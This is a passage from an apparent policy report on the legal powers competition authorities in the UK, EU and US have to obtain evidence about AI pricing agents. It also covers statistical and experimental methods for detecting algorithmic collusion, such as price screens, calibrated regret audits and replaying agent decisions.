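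These powers don't help if the relevant version of the system no longer exists. The Act makes it unlawful to destroy, falsify or conceal relevant information without a reasonable excuse. If the CMA is investigating a suspected breach of its digital markets rules, or is likely to, the duty to preserve information applies to anyone who knows or suspects this, which could include a model supplier. In an investigation into whether to designate a firm for the first time, the duty applies only to the firm and those connected to it, and only once they know about the investigation, so an independent supplier could go on deleting old versions.

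A section 69 notice can fill part of this gap, because it can require someone to collect and retain information they would not normally keep. The CMA could tell a supplier to save a copy of each version of a model before replacing it. It has no equally clear power to do so in an ordinary cartel case, where it has to rely on the general duty not to destroy evidence. In either case, an order cannot recover a model that has already been deleted.

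A section 69 test can help the CMA establish whether there is a competition problem. The Act also allows experiments later, when the CMA has found a problem and is choosing a remedy. The explanatory notes describe a three-month trial in which a mobile operating system shows four different menus of search engines to 1% of its users. The CMA would then impose the menu that did most to encourage switching.

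### The proposal to extend these powers

In January 2026 the UK government's consultation *Refining our competition regime* proposed giving the CMA similar powers in all its competition and consumer protection work, as one of several changes to make the system faster and more predictable. The government accepted that written information is sometimes not enough. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the CMA could require businesses to generate information about their algorithms, change what consumers see, and run A/B tests, which compare how similar groups of users respond to different versions of a service.

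This would let the CMA order Alder and Birch to run the same set of test prices through their current agents, without first showing that either firm was powerful. The CMA could also get evidence from a firm it did not suspect, such as a third retailer using the same model.

The CMA welcomed the package, which it saw as specific refinements rather than fundamental reform. The consumer group Which? also supported the algorithm powers. Opponents included the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the US think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), and the technology trade body Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

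Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* called the powers "disproportionately intrusive". It objected to making businesses generate simulated outputs, perform specified tests and alter how they present their services to users. But some of these requirements are much more intrusive than others. If Alder runs a copy of its agent on invented prices, no customer is affected, and the test mainly takes staff time and computing. If Alder has to change its real prices, it may lose sales, and some customers may pay more.

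The cost of a live test also depends on its size. Suppose Alder sells 3,000 coffee machines a month and the CMA makes it charge £20 less on 5% of them for one month. If the number of sales stays the same, the direct cost is 150 × £20, or £3,000, which is small compared with the harm if both shops have been overcharging by £40 on every machine. A test that changed every price for three months could cost 60 times as much, £180,000, even before Birch's agent responded. The objection is therefore much stronger against an unlimited power to alter live services than against tests on a copy. A law could require the CMA to try simulation first, or to explain why simulation would not be enough.

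A live test can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. If Alder's lower price sets off a price war, Birch loses money because of the investigation, and so might a smaller shop that had no part in the original price rise. Consumers would gain for a while, but the CMA would have caused the disruption it was trying to measure.

ITIF's *Comments to the UK Department for Business and Trade for Its Consultation* (2026) complained, in a passage about decision-making committees, that firms under investigation already struggle to get adequate information about the evidence against them. The problem would be worse if the evidence came from a test, because a firm that receives only a summary cannot check whether the CMA chose unrealistic inputs or ran the system too few times. CCIA (2026) objected to another part of the package, the test for intervening in a market, arguing that the government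 was "watering down the conditions for the use of intrusive powers". If the CMA could both intervene more easily and order live experiments, it would have considerably more influence over businesses than either change alone would give it.

These seem to be good arguments for limiting the power and for giving firms full access to the test results. They are weaker arguments for denying the CMA the power, because it would then often have to rely on tests that the firm had designed, run and paid for in its own defence.

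The powers may not become law. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead further UK competition reforms to proceed under competition reform* reported that a summary of a Competition Reform Bill accompanied the King's Speech in May 2026, before the government had formally responded to the consultation. The summary did not mention the algorithm powers. At the end of October the UK government was still analysing the responses. Its website listed the consultation as published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and later ministers may have different priorities.

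### The EU's older and newer laws

The European Commission's powers depend on which law it is enforcing. For cartels and abuse of dominance, it relies on Regulation 1/2003, which applies to firms of any size. The Commission can demand "all necessary information", copy business records in whatever form a firm keeps them, and ask staff about facts and documents during an inspection. Outside an inspection, people can refuse to be interviewed.

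A firm can be required to do substantial work to answer a request for information. In Qualcomm (2021), which arose from a predatory pricing investigation of the chipmaker, the EU Court of Justice upheld a request that required the company to compile a large amount of information. This suggests that the Commission could make Alder assemble a full price history from scattered logs. Requiring the result of an experiment that nobody has run, on the grounds that it is "necessary information", would be a bigger step. The Commission could argue this, but a firm would have good reason to challenge it.

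The Digital Markets Act sets out the Commission's powers more explicitly. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the Commission designates, and prohibits them from favouring their own products and services in rankings, among other things. The Commission can require access to any data, algorithms and information about testing, and can ask for explanations of them. During an inspection it can demand explanations of the firm's IT systems and record the answers. It can also appoint outside experts and order a gatekeeper to retain documents.

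The Digital Services Act has similar provisions for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services may have to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms, including those that recommend content. The Act deals with matters such as illegal content and risks to public debate, not competition, but it offers an example of how to preserve evidence about a changing system. In January 2025 the Commission ordered the social network X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of that year.

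The Digital Markets Act doesn't give the Commission the CMA's express power to specify a test and make a firm perform it. If a gatekeeper's engineers cannot say why their ranking system demoted a particular seller, the Commission might want a new test. The firm might agree to run it, or the Commission's experts might be able to run it with the access they have.

The Commission also cannot simply use these newer laws to avoid the limits of Regulation 1/2003. The laws cover only certain large firms, and the Commission must in principle use information only for the purpose for which it was collected. Officials investigating Alder and Birch would have weaker powers than colleagues examining a gatekeeper's rankings.

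### Reforming Regulation 1/2003

The European Commission has acknowledged that its older powers are out of date. In July 2025, its *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025) set out several options for dealing with digital evidence. The Commission could gain a separate power to order firms to preserve information. It could inspect business records wherever firms store them, without entering their premises. It could also summon people for questioning, which would end its reliance on voluntary interviews.

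A preservation order would probably help most in auditing an opaque system. It could specify what a firm must keep, such as the model version, instructions, settings and data feed, so the firm would not have to guess what might be relevant. But an order also alerts the firm to the investigation, so in a suspected cartel the Commission would want to inspect before sending the order or on the same day.

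Compulsory interviews would help establish who chose the system and whether anyone noticed warning signs, but they would reveal much less about why an agent set a particular price. Remote inspection would make it easier to collect logs from cloud services. But none of the options would let the Commission order a test, a power the CMA already has over designated firms.

ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission on the Revision of EU Antitrust Procedures* (2025) ranked the options almost in the opposite order. It warned that preservation orders could be too burdensome and that wider inspections would apply EU rules outside EU territory. It considered interviews much less burdensome, provided witnesses had proper procedural protection. That ranking makes sense if the main aim is to limit companies' costs.

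The burden of a preservation order depends on what it covers. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, so saving a new version every week for a year would require about 52 terabytes, which a large supplier could easily manage. Keeping every customer interaction would be far more expensive and would create privacy problems. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003 what changes could companies face* reports that companies worry about extra IT costs from preservation orders, and that remote inspections raise questions about data protection, trade secrets and the rights of defence.

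The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a presentation to national governments, counted 82 responses to its consultation, including 21 from national competition authorities, 29 from companies and business associations, and only two from consumer organisations. The national authorities broadly supported preservation orders, wider inspections and interviews. Other respondents had mixed views but generally wanted safeguards to accompany any new powers. Hogan Lovells describes this as a familiar trade-off between faster evidence gathering and stronger protection for defence rights, privacy and confidential legal advice.

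By April 2026, the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* page listed consultations and a workshop but no legislative proposal. The Commission had planned to publish one in the third quarter of 2026 and for the Council, which represents national governments, to adopt it in 2027 or 2028. Investigators are therefore unlikely to have any of these powers before 2027.

### What the AI Act passes on

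The EU's AI Act creates another possible source of evidence. Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether AI systems comply with the Act. Under Article 74, they must send the Commission and the relevant national competition authorities an annual report of any information they have come across that may be of interest for enforcing competition law.

This could produce useful leads, but it doesn't empower the surveillance authorities to investigate on a competition authority's behalf. An annual report might also arrive after a supplier had replaced the model. The surveillance authorities' access is strongest for systems the Act classes as high-risk. They can obtain the training and testing data, and sometimes the source code if other checks have proved insufficient. Software that prices life or health insurance for individuals is high-risk, but an agent pricing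 coffee machines normally isn't.

The Commission also supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind Alder's and Birch's agents. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes draft rules for obtaining access to a provider's source code, model weights and computing infrastructure, and for appointing independent experts. These powers are meant for evaluating models to enforce the AI Act. An evaluation might show that a model tends to punish price cuts, but it would not reveal Alder's instructions to the model or the prices the model received, so a competition investigator would still need evidence from the retailers.

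### Demands and studies in the United States

The main American tool in a civil antitrust investigation is the civil investigative demand. Before it files a case, the Department of Justice can use one to demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from any person it believes has relevant material. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar power. Recipients can challenge a demand in court or, at the FTC, ask the agency to limit or withdraw it. If a recipient refuses to comply, the agency needs a court order to enforce the demand.

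These demands can reach pricing data, source code and the engineers who wrote it. They don't expressly allow the agencies to order an experiment, but once a case is in court, the federal rules on evidence gathering let one side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronically stored information. A judge can limit the request if it is too burdensome.

An agency investigating an opaque system may need a test to find out whether it has a case, but it can demand the test as of right only after filing the case. The Third Circuit recognised a similar problem for the guests suing the Atlantic City casino-hotels. A company may still agree to a test during the investigation, especially if it thinks the result will help its defence.

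Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports about their business and practices, even when it is not pursuing a particular legal case. In July 2024 the agency used this power to question eight companies about "surveillance pricing", in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices. Several supplied pricing tools or advice to other businesses, so one set of orders could provide information about many sellers.

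That makes section 6(b) well suited to finding out how an industry uses AI, including which suppliers serve competing firms and what data they collect. It is less suited to explaining a particular price, because the companies write the reports themselves.

### Trade secrets and self-incrimination

Companies often call their algorithms trade secrets, but this does not normally entitle them to withhold the algorithms from an authority. The authority has to keep the information confidential. The FTC, for instance, may not publish trade secrets it obtains through a section 6(b) study.

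Confidentiality is harder to protect when several firms are under investigation. Suppose the Commission tests Alder's agent and relies on the result in a case against both retailers. Birch needs to examine the test to defend itself, but Alder would want to keep its pricing system from Birch above all. One solution is a confidentiality ring, in which a few outside lawyers and economists may study the material but not share it with their client. In its 2025 options, the Commission suggested making these rings a standard part of access to its files. Respondents other than the national authorities supported the idea, as long as the companies could see non-confidential versions of the key documents.

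A confidentiality ring would be especially useful for AI evidence because Birch's experts could rerun the test rather than just read about it. But the ring would exclude Birch's own engineers, who might be the only people able to spot a mistake in how the investigators had set up the market data.

Compelled tests may also conflict with the right against self-incrimination. In Orkem (1989), the EU Court held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents, but not answers that would amount to admitting an infringement. The CMA is subject to a similar limit. In Saunders (1996), the European Court of Human Rights distinguished a suspect's compelled statements from material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents or blood samples.

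A test result does not fit either category. The price that Alder's agent chooses in a hypothetical situation did not exist until the CMA asked for it, but nobody at Alder decided what it would be. The blood sample seems the closer comparison, since a laboratory also produces new information from something that already existed. The comparison is weaker if the CMA makes Alder ask its language model whether it has been colluding. The reply would look much more like a statement from the firm, and it might well be false. An authority would face less legal risk, and would probably learn more, if it compelled the firm to record the agent's prices but did not make it question the model about collusion.

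American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, although individuals do. A company therefore cannot withhold its pricing records because they would incriminate it.

### When a supplier abroad holds the model

Suppose the company that supplies Alder's agent is in California and has no office in the UK. The CMA can make Alder hand over its own records, but Alder has no copy of the model and may know little about when the supplier changed it.

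The CMA could write to the supplier directly. In a case involving BMW and Volkswagen, the Court of Appeal held that a notice under the Competition Act could require the German parent companies to produce documents held abroad. But those firms were under investigation and had large businesses in the UK. A supplier that has broken no rules and has little connection with the UK could resist more easily, and the CMA might struggle to collect a fine from it.

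The digital markets regime is clearer about what the CMA can reach. The CMA can demand information stored outside the UK, and its power of access to designated firms extends to services located abroad, presumably including a model running in a foreign data centre. But it cannot enter premises abroad or make a person outside the UK attend an interview. It might therefore obtain the test results without being able to question the engineer who understands how the supplier configured the system.

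The Commission has met similar resistance over data on foreign servers. In 2024 the Chinese security-equipment company Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend an inspection under the EU's foreign subsidies rules, partly because the Commission wanted emails held in China. The court's President refused. The proposed change to Regulation 1/2003 would cover records wherever they are stored, an option ITIF considers extraterritorial.

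An authority can also ask its counterpart in the supplier's country for help. Under the UK's digital markets regime, a firm must preserve relevant information if it knows or suspects that the CMA is helping, or is likely to help, an overseas regulator investigate it. Cooperation takes time, though, and the two countries may disagree about whether the conduct is illegal.

The simplest approach may be to go through Alder. It already sends market data to the model and receives prices in return, so it could send test data through the same connection without holding the weights. If Parliament extended the section 69 powers to ordinary competition cases, the CMA could require Alder to do this. The supplier would only need to keep providing its normal service, but it could still spoil the test by blocking unusual requests or updating the model partway through. The CMA would be testing whichever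 version the supplier was offering at the time.

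## Testing for collusion from prices and sales records

Alder's supplier kept no copy of the model that set the spring prices, but the prices are much easier to recover. Anyone could have collected them from the two shops' websites, and the shops' accounts should show how many coffee machines they sold at each price. An authority can analyse these records without access to either AI agent. It can also check public prices before the firms know it is interested in them.

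### Screens for suspicious prices

One common screen, or statistical check on market data, measures how much prices vary. Cartel members have to renegotiate to change their price, which is slow and risky, so they may keep it the same even when costs change. If the wholesale price of a coffee machine rose and fell by 10% over a year while every shop's retail price stayed almost flat, an authority might reasonably look for an explanation.

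Low price variance is probably a weaker sign of collusion when software sets the prices. An algorithm can change prices without anyone having to meet first, so it could make many small changes a day and still keep the average high.

Other screens look for prices that move in parallel, or for a structural break, meaning a lasting change in how prices behave. Alder's and Birch's price rises would probably trigger both. Some evidence supports looking for parallel prices. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) cites studies that found higher consumer prices and more closely correlated bids in auctions with known collusion.

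But AI systems can produce parallel prices without any coordination. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) points out that firms' predictions can become correlated if they train their algorithms on similar data or start from similar pre-trained models. If Alder's and Birch's agents ran on the same language model, both might forecast strong demand in June and raise their prices on the same day. Customers could still lose out, but the authority would have found only similar forecasts, not an agreement.

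Even an accurate screen can produce more false alarms than real cases, because most markets are not collusive. For example, an authority might screen 1,000 markets, 20 of which have colluding sellers. If the screen catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will produce 16 real cases and 49 false alarms, so about three quarters of the flagged markets will have no collusion. The CMA, which screens public tenders for bid rigging, treats screening as one part of the evidence and not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis.

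### What happened at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of pricing software in a real market, used structural breaks for a different purpose, to work out which firms had adopted the software. It studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. The stations' prices are public, and the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), which summarises an earlier draft of the study, describes prices at one-minute intervals for 16,027 stations. But the data did not show who or what had set each price.

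The researchers therefore looked for changes in behaviour that they would expect from AI pricing software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers, list four measures:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it responded to changes in crude oil prices
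- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each measure at each station, the researchers tested every week as a possible break. They used the F-statistic, which is larger the more a statistical model's fit improves when it allows for a change in that week. They took the week with the highest value as the most likely break. A single break could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four measures had their most likely breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which fits when suppliers began to promote the software widely.

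A station might buy the software because a nearby competitor has just closed, which would have raised its margin anyway, so comparing adopters' margins with other stations' would not isolate the software's effect. The researchers instead used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for head office's decision to support it. For a national brand, that decision probably has little to do with conditions in one town. The approach would mislead if brands that promoted the software also changed something else that raised margins, such as their wholesale terms.

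Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but the effect depended on local competition. Stations with no local competitor did not gain. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. This is hard to explain if the software simply helped stations judge demand, because a local monopolist would benefit from that too.

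Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose by almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. This figure is somewhat uncertain, as MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30% in its notice of a talk by Ershov. The often-quoted 28% for two-station markets comes from the earlier draft. If a station's margin is 10 cents a litre, a 40% increase adds 4 cents, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

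The researchers also found that once every station in a market had adopted, stations became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a competitor's cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. Such an immediate response could deter competitors from cutting prices at all. Clark and Ershov call it "somewhat analogous" to punishment or price matching.

The study is good evidence that pricing software weakened competition, but it does not show how. The OECD distinguishes software that learns not to compete from software that fails to learn how to compete. There may also have been no collusion. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) shows that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, because a seller that expects a rival to match any price cut at once has little to gain from making one.

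The researchers also could not see which software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. If two neighbouring stations shared a supplier, it could act as a hub passing information between them, while stations with separate suppliers would be closer to Alder and Birch. Clark and Ershov, who say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved, recommend that authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software. An authority could do this with information notices instead of inferring adoption from changes in behaviour.

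### The profit a seller passes up

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a more demanding test, which auditors would apply to one seller at a time. They assume that a competing seller does roughly the best it can, given its rivals' current prices. A colluding seller could take customers by cutting its price today, but holds back to avoid retaliation later. Regret is the extra profit the seller would have made by consistently choosing a different price from the one it chose.

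In Harrington's example market, a colluding firm earns 4 per period by keeping its price high but could earn 6 by undercutting its rival, so it passes up 2 each period. The regret calculation holds the rival's prices fixed to exclude the retaliation that undercutting would provoke.

The formula compares what the seller earned with what it would have earned under a replacement rule, such as "whenever you charged £10, charge £9 instead":

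R(σ, c) = (1/T) × Σₜ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

T is the number of pricing periods, pₜ is the price the seller charged in period t, and c is the cost of one unit. The replacement rule, σ, turns each price into another, and xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold in period t at price p. The bracket contains the profit under the rule minus the actual profit, and the formula averages this difference over all periods. Calibrated regret is this average for the rule that would have earned the seller the most.

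For example, a seller might charge £10 for a product that costs it £4 and sell 50 units a day, when it would sell 80 at £9. It earns £6 × 50, or £300 a day, but would earn £5 × 80, or £400, at the lower price. Its regret is £100 a day, so it would fail any test with a limit below that.

"Calibrated" means that the rule can change some of the seller's prices and leave others alone. A weaker test would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Hartline and colleagues give an example of collusion that this weaker test would miss. Two sellers serve buyers whose limits range up to £1, and one seller can recognise buyers who would pay no more than 50p at either shop. It charges those buyers 30p and everyone else 66p, which is also its rival's price. No single price would earn it more, because the 30p sales bring in extra profit. But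 it would earn more by charging 60p whenever it now charges 66p, and calibrated regret detects this.

Calibration also avoids penalising sellers for reacting to the same information. Hotels in a business district face higher demand during the week, so their prices rise and fall together even if they compete fiercely. Each hotel can have low regret if its weekday price is close to the best one for weekdays.

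Hartline and colleagues would require pricing algorithms to keep passing this test. Computer scientists already know of algorithms that achieve low calibrated regret over time whatever the other sellers do, so a firm could not argue that its competitors' behaviour made compliance impossible.

### Estimating sales at prices the seller did not charge

The auditors know how many units the seller sold at £10 on a particular day, but not how many it would have sold at £9 that day. Without that second number, they cannot calculate the seller's regret.

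The 2024 audit gets this information from the seller's price experiments. Many learning algorithms choose prices partly at random, so an algorithm that usually charges £10 will sometimes charge £9. For each period, the seller must record the probability it gave to every possible price, the price it posted, and how much it sold. Few firms are likely to keep such records unless a law requires them to.

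The probabilities matter because an algorithm may experiment more in some conditions than in others. Suppose half of all days are busy. At £9 the shop would sell 100 units on a busy day and 60 on a quiet one, an average of 80. Its algorithm chooses £9 with a probability of 20% on busy days and 5% on quiet days. Over 200 days it charges £9 on about 20 busy days and 5 quiet ones, and sells an average of 92 units on those days. An auditor who used this average would overestimate the profit from cutting the price.

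To correct for this, the auditor divides each day's sales by the recorded probability of that day's price, and enters zero for the days when the shop charged something else. Each busy day at £9 counts as 100 ÷ 0.2, or 500, and each quiet one as 60 ÷ 0.05, or 1,200. The total is 20 × 500 plus 5 × 1,200, or 16,000. Dividing by all 200 days gives the right answer of 80. Rare observations get more weight because each one represents many similar days on which the shop did not try £9.

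A dishonest firm could invent probabilities afterwards to improve its test result. Hartline and colleagues think firms could use cryptography to prove that they drew each price from the distribution they recorded.

### How much data the test needs

The paper gives a number of pricing periods that is enough for a reliable result:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × P/ε)² × (1/m + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest possible price, α is the acceptable chance of a wrong result, and ε is the acceptable margin of error in the estimated regret. m is the lowest probability that the algorithm ever gave to any price, so testing an algorithm that rarely experiments requires much more data.

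The test can require decades of sales data. Suppose the seller with two possible prices, £9 and £10, has 100 potential customers a day and draws a new price for each. With a unit cost of £4, its regret is £1 per customer. For a margin of error of 50p, a 5% chance of a wrong result and a minimum probability of 10%, the formula gives about 1.97 million customers, or 54 years of trading. If the algorithm charged each price half the time, 146,000 customers would be enough, but that is still four years of trading.

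Most shops don't draw a new price for each customer, and a shop that set its price once an hour would need more than 200 years to reach 1.97 million periods. The formula gives an amount of data that is enough in a very wide range of conditions, so an actual test might need much less. Even so, the method looks better suited to a large online marketplace than to Alder, which sells 3,000 coffee machines a month.

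Extra experimentation also costs the seller money. Hartline and colleagues show how to adapt an existing algorithm by making it sometimes pick a price at random. If £9 is the best price for our seller, charging £10 on one day in ten loses it £100 on that day, or an average of £10 a day out of a possible £400. That seems tolerable, but with 50 possible prices, giving each a probability of at least 1% would mean choosing at random half the time, which a sensible retailer would not accept.

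The seller passes only if its estimated regret plus the margin of error is below the limit, so a firm that competes normally can fail if it experiments too little for its records to give a precise estimate.

### Prices the seller never tried

In 2025, Hartline and colleagues removed the requirement that every price have some chance of appearing. They noted that shops have ordinary reasons to avoid certain prices, such as a preference for £2.99 over £3.00. The refined audit tests pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the data. If the records contain no information about sales at a particular price, the auditor assumes whatever would look worst for the seller.

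Our seller may have tried £9 and £10 but never £9.50. If customers do not buy more when the price goes up, it could have sold at most 80 units at £9.50. Each unit costs £8, so the pessimistic profit at £9.50 is £1.50 × 80 = £120, compared with £100 at £10. The seller therefore has a pessimistic regret of £20 a day, although its true regret may be zero. It passes if the authority's limit is above £20. Otherwise, it can try £9.50 for a while and record the sales.

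The refinement may also help when nobody recorded the probabilities, which is probably usual for past conduct. An auditor can group the prices from a short period and estimate each price's probability from how often it appeared. This works if the algorithm changes its behaviour slowly. It would be less reliable for a language-model agent whose supplier replaced the model halfway through the period, as Alder's did in May.

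Either version of the audit tests only how the algorithm behaved in one run. A pass for Alder this year would not show that the same agent would compete against a different rival, or against Birch next year.

### Why the authority needs to know costs

So far the auditor has known that each unit costs £4. With a higher cost, the same prices and sales can lead to the opposite result:

| Unit cost | Daily profit at £10 (50 sales) | Daily profit at £9 (80 sales) | Regret from charging £10 | Result if the limit is £20 |
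|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | £300 | £400 | £100 | Fail |
| £6 | £200 | £240 | £40 | Fail |
| £8 | £100 | £80 | £0 | Pass |

Cutting the price brings in 30 more customers, but they add little profit if each unit costs the seller almost as much as it sells for. If each unit costs more than about £7.33, the seller earns more at £10.

An authority that does not know a seller's exact cost has to use a range. Hartline and colleagues give the seller the benefit of the doubt by choosing the cost in that range with the lowest regret. If the authority knows only that the cost is between £3 and £8, a seller whose true cost is £4 passes even though it charges more than a competing firm would, because its records look just like those of an honest seller with a cost of £8.

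The 2025 paper found that this can happen without any attempt to deceive. Its simulated sellers used Q-learning and had reached supracompetitive prices. The audit correctly found high regret when the cost range was narrow and accurate, but the estimated regret was low when the range extended far above the sellers' actual cost. An authority that knows little about costs may therefore miss the conduct it is looking for.

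In some industries this should be easy to fix. Alder has invoices for its coffee machines, and an information notice can require it to produce them. Where firms enter their own costs into pricing software, the 2024 paper suggests that the software could log those figures and auditors could require prices to be competitive for the logged cost. A firm that had entered £150 as the cost of a machine would find it hard to tell the CMA that the cost was £190.

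Other costs are more debatable. When a hotel sells a room tonight, it loses the chance to sell it to a later customer who might pay more, and no invoice records what that chance was worth. The audit also assumes that the seller's cost stays the same, which is more realistic for coffee machines than for petrol. Auditors could split the records whenever the wholesale price changed, but they would then have less data for each test.

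### False alarms and missed collusion

Cost changes that affect every seller also often cause false alarms in screens. If the wholesale price of coffee machines rises by £20, every shop may raise its price in the same week. Hespanhol and Aswani try to separate such shocks from collusion with a test in which the authority observes both the sellers' prices and the shocks. The authority finds the demand conditions that would make those prices as close as possible to competitive ones, then checks whether the remaining differences look like ordinary mistakes or follow some other pattern.

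The method allows for mistakes because earlier tests often assumed that competing firms set exactly the right price, and so flagged too many of them as colluding. But the authority must still observe the shock and know roughly what pattern ordinary mistakes follow. If a television programme made coffee machines fashionable and the authority didn't notice, it could mistake the effect for collusion.

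The regret audit is less reliable when pricing software reacts quickly. Alder's agent matched Birch's April price cut within an hour, so daily sales figures would hide most of what Birch gained from it. An auditor using those figures might conclude that Birch had nothing to gain from undercutting and therefore no regret. Hourly records would be better, but if the agents matched each other within seconds, there would be almost no sales to measure while one firm was cheaper.

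Looking for retaliation can also miss cases. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that near-monopoly prices can arise even when neither seller's strategy contains a threat. One seller uses a learning algorithm with low regret. The other chooses a pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random prices would, and this policy need not respond to the first seller. An investigator who searched the price records for retaliation would find none and might clear both firms.

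The regret audit could still catch one of the sellers. If every seller has low calibrated regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by departing from its usual prices while the others kept to theirs. Near-monopoly prices are not normally such an equilibrium when the sellers offer similar products, so at least one seller should fail the audit. But an authority that audited only the firm with the learning algorithm could clear that firm and never discover why prices were so high.

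Other limits would remain even with better records. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests of price levels cannot detect some forms of coordination.

### What an authority could do with the result

A suspicious pattern in prices can help to justify opening a case. If two firms' prices rose in parallel soon after both adopted new software, while wholesale costs stayed flat, that would help give the CMA reasonable grounds for suspicion. A false alarm at this stage takes up the firms' time and leaves them with legal fees, which is a good reason to check for common shocks first, but it does not result in a fine.

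A failed regret audit would be stronger evidence, and it might be fair to make the seller explain it. Clark and Ershov describe a similar idea from Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the government. In 2018 it suggested that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, the law might in some cases require firms to prove that their algorithm had not contributed to an infringement. A seller that failed the regret audit could answer by showing that its costs were higher than the authority thought, or that it had too few sales for a reliable estimate. The seller can usually prove either much more easily than the authority can. But the burden of proof should not shift merely because the seller's data were thin, as the 2024 test would allow, because small firms would then have to prove their innocence just for being small.

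Regret alone should not be enough for a finding of collusion. A seller can have high regret because it is careless or because its algorithm learns badly. It can also have regret from charging too little, which might be useful evidence in a predatory pricing case. Suppose the dominant retailer that sells 10,000 kettles a year at £16 could sell 9,000 at £21. With a variable cost of £12 per kettle, it would earn £81,000 towards its fixed costs instead of £40,000. The £41,000 it gives up every year would need an explanation, which might be clumsy pricing or a plan to drive out a rival.

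Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, is more optimistic. He argues that because algorithms follow predictable computational rules, technical or economic tests can reveal the strategy behind a firm's behaviour and solve the problem of proof. This seems too strong for tests that use only market records, which can show that a price was unprofitable in the short run but not that the firms had any understanding with each other. In a US case, such pricing might count as conduct against the firm's own interest, though that plus factor proves little in a market with few sellers.

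The evidence would carry more weight in a UK market investigation, where the CMA does not have to prove an understanding between firms. The CMA could combine a regret audit with cost records and a comparison of markets where different numbers of firms had adopted the software. It would need to estimate the harm to customers separately, because regret measures only the profit the seller gave up. In the example with a unit cost of £4, the seller gave up £100 a day. Customers lost £50 a day because 50 people each paid £1 too much, and the 30 who went without also lost whatever the machine would have been worth to them above £9.

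## Running experiments on a firm's AI system

An authority that can run Alder's agent, or make the firm run it, can test what the agent would have charged if Birch's had stayed at £200. Sales records can't show this. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, pointed out that authorities and courts could subpoena a pricing algorithm and test it in a close copy of the industry.

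### What the authority has to reproduce

To test a language-model agent, an authority needs to know what information the agent sees and how it sets prices, as well as the name of the model and the firm's instruction. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, put such agents into a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. When two agents each saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period, they could keep prices well above cost. In another set-up, each agent saw only a summary of how its own prices had performed, and every 25 periods it set the probabilities that the software used to draw the actual prices. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

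To run a faithful copy of Alder's agent, the CMA would therefore need:

- the exact model version and its settings, including how much randomness they allow
- the instruction, and any notes the agent keeps from one decision to the next
- the data feed, including how far back it goes and how quickly Birch's prices arrive
- the timing of decisions, and any rules in the surrounding software, such as a minimum price

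### Replaying a decision with one input changed

The easiest experiment is to rerun a decision the system has already made. Suppose that at noon on 14 June Alder's agent received Birch's price of £240, a wholesale price of £150 and the week's sales figures, and chose £240. The CMA would first run the copy on those inputs 100 times to check that it still chose about £240. It would then change only Birch's price, to £200, and run the copy another 100 times. If the average price it chose fell to £201, the agent was following Birch. If the average stayed near £240, the agent was probably relying on something else, such as strong sales.

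Replays work especially well for ranking systems. If a marketplace's own kettle ranks first, but falls to fifth when only the seller's name is changed, that is fairly direct evidence of self-preferencing.

Experiments on single decisions reveal less about collusion, because investigators cannot tell from one decision whether an agent that matches a rival's price cut is competing or punishing the rival. An agent's memory also complicates the test. If Alder's agent reads its own notes before each decision, and the notes record that Birch has held its price at £240, a test input that puts Birch's price at £200 contradicts them. Investigators would have to replay a longer period and let the agent write new notes as it went.

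### Putting copies in a simulated market

To see how two agents affect each other, the authority can connect copies of both to a program that simulates the customers. The program calculates each shop's sales from the two prices and sends the results to the agents, which then choose new prices. The authority has to supply the costs and a demand formula, which it can estimate from sales records. It can then use that formula to calculate the competitive price and compare it with the price the agents settle on.

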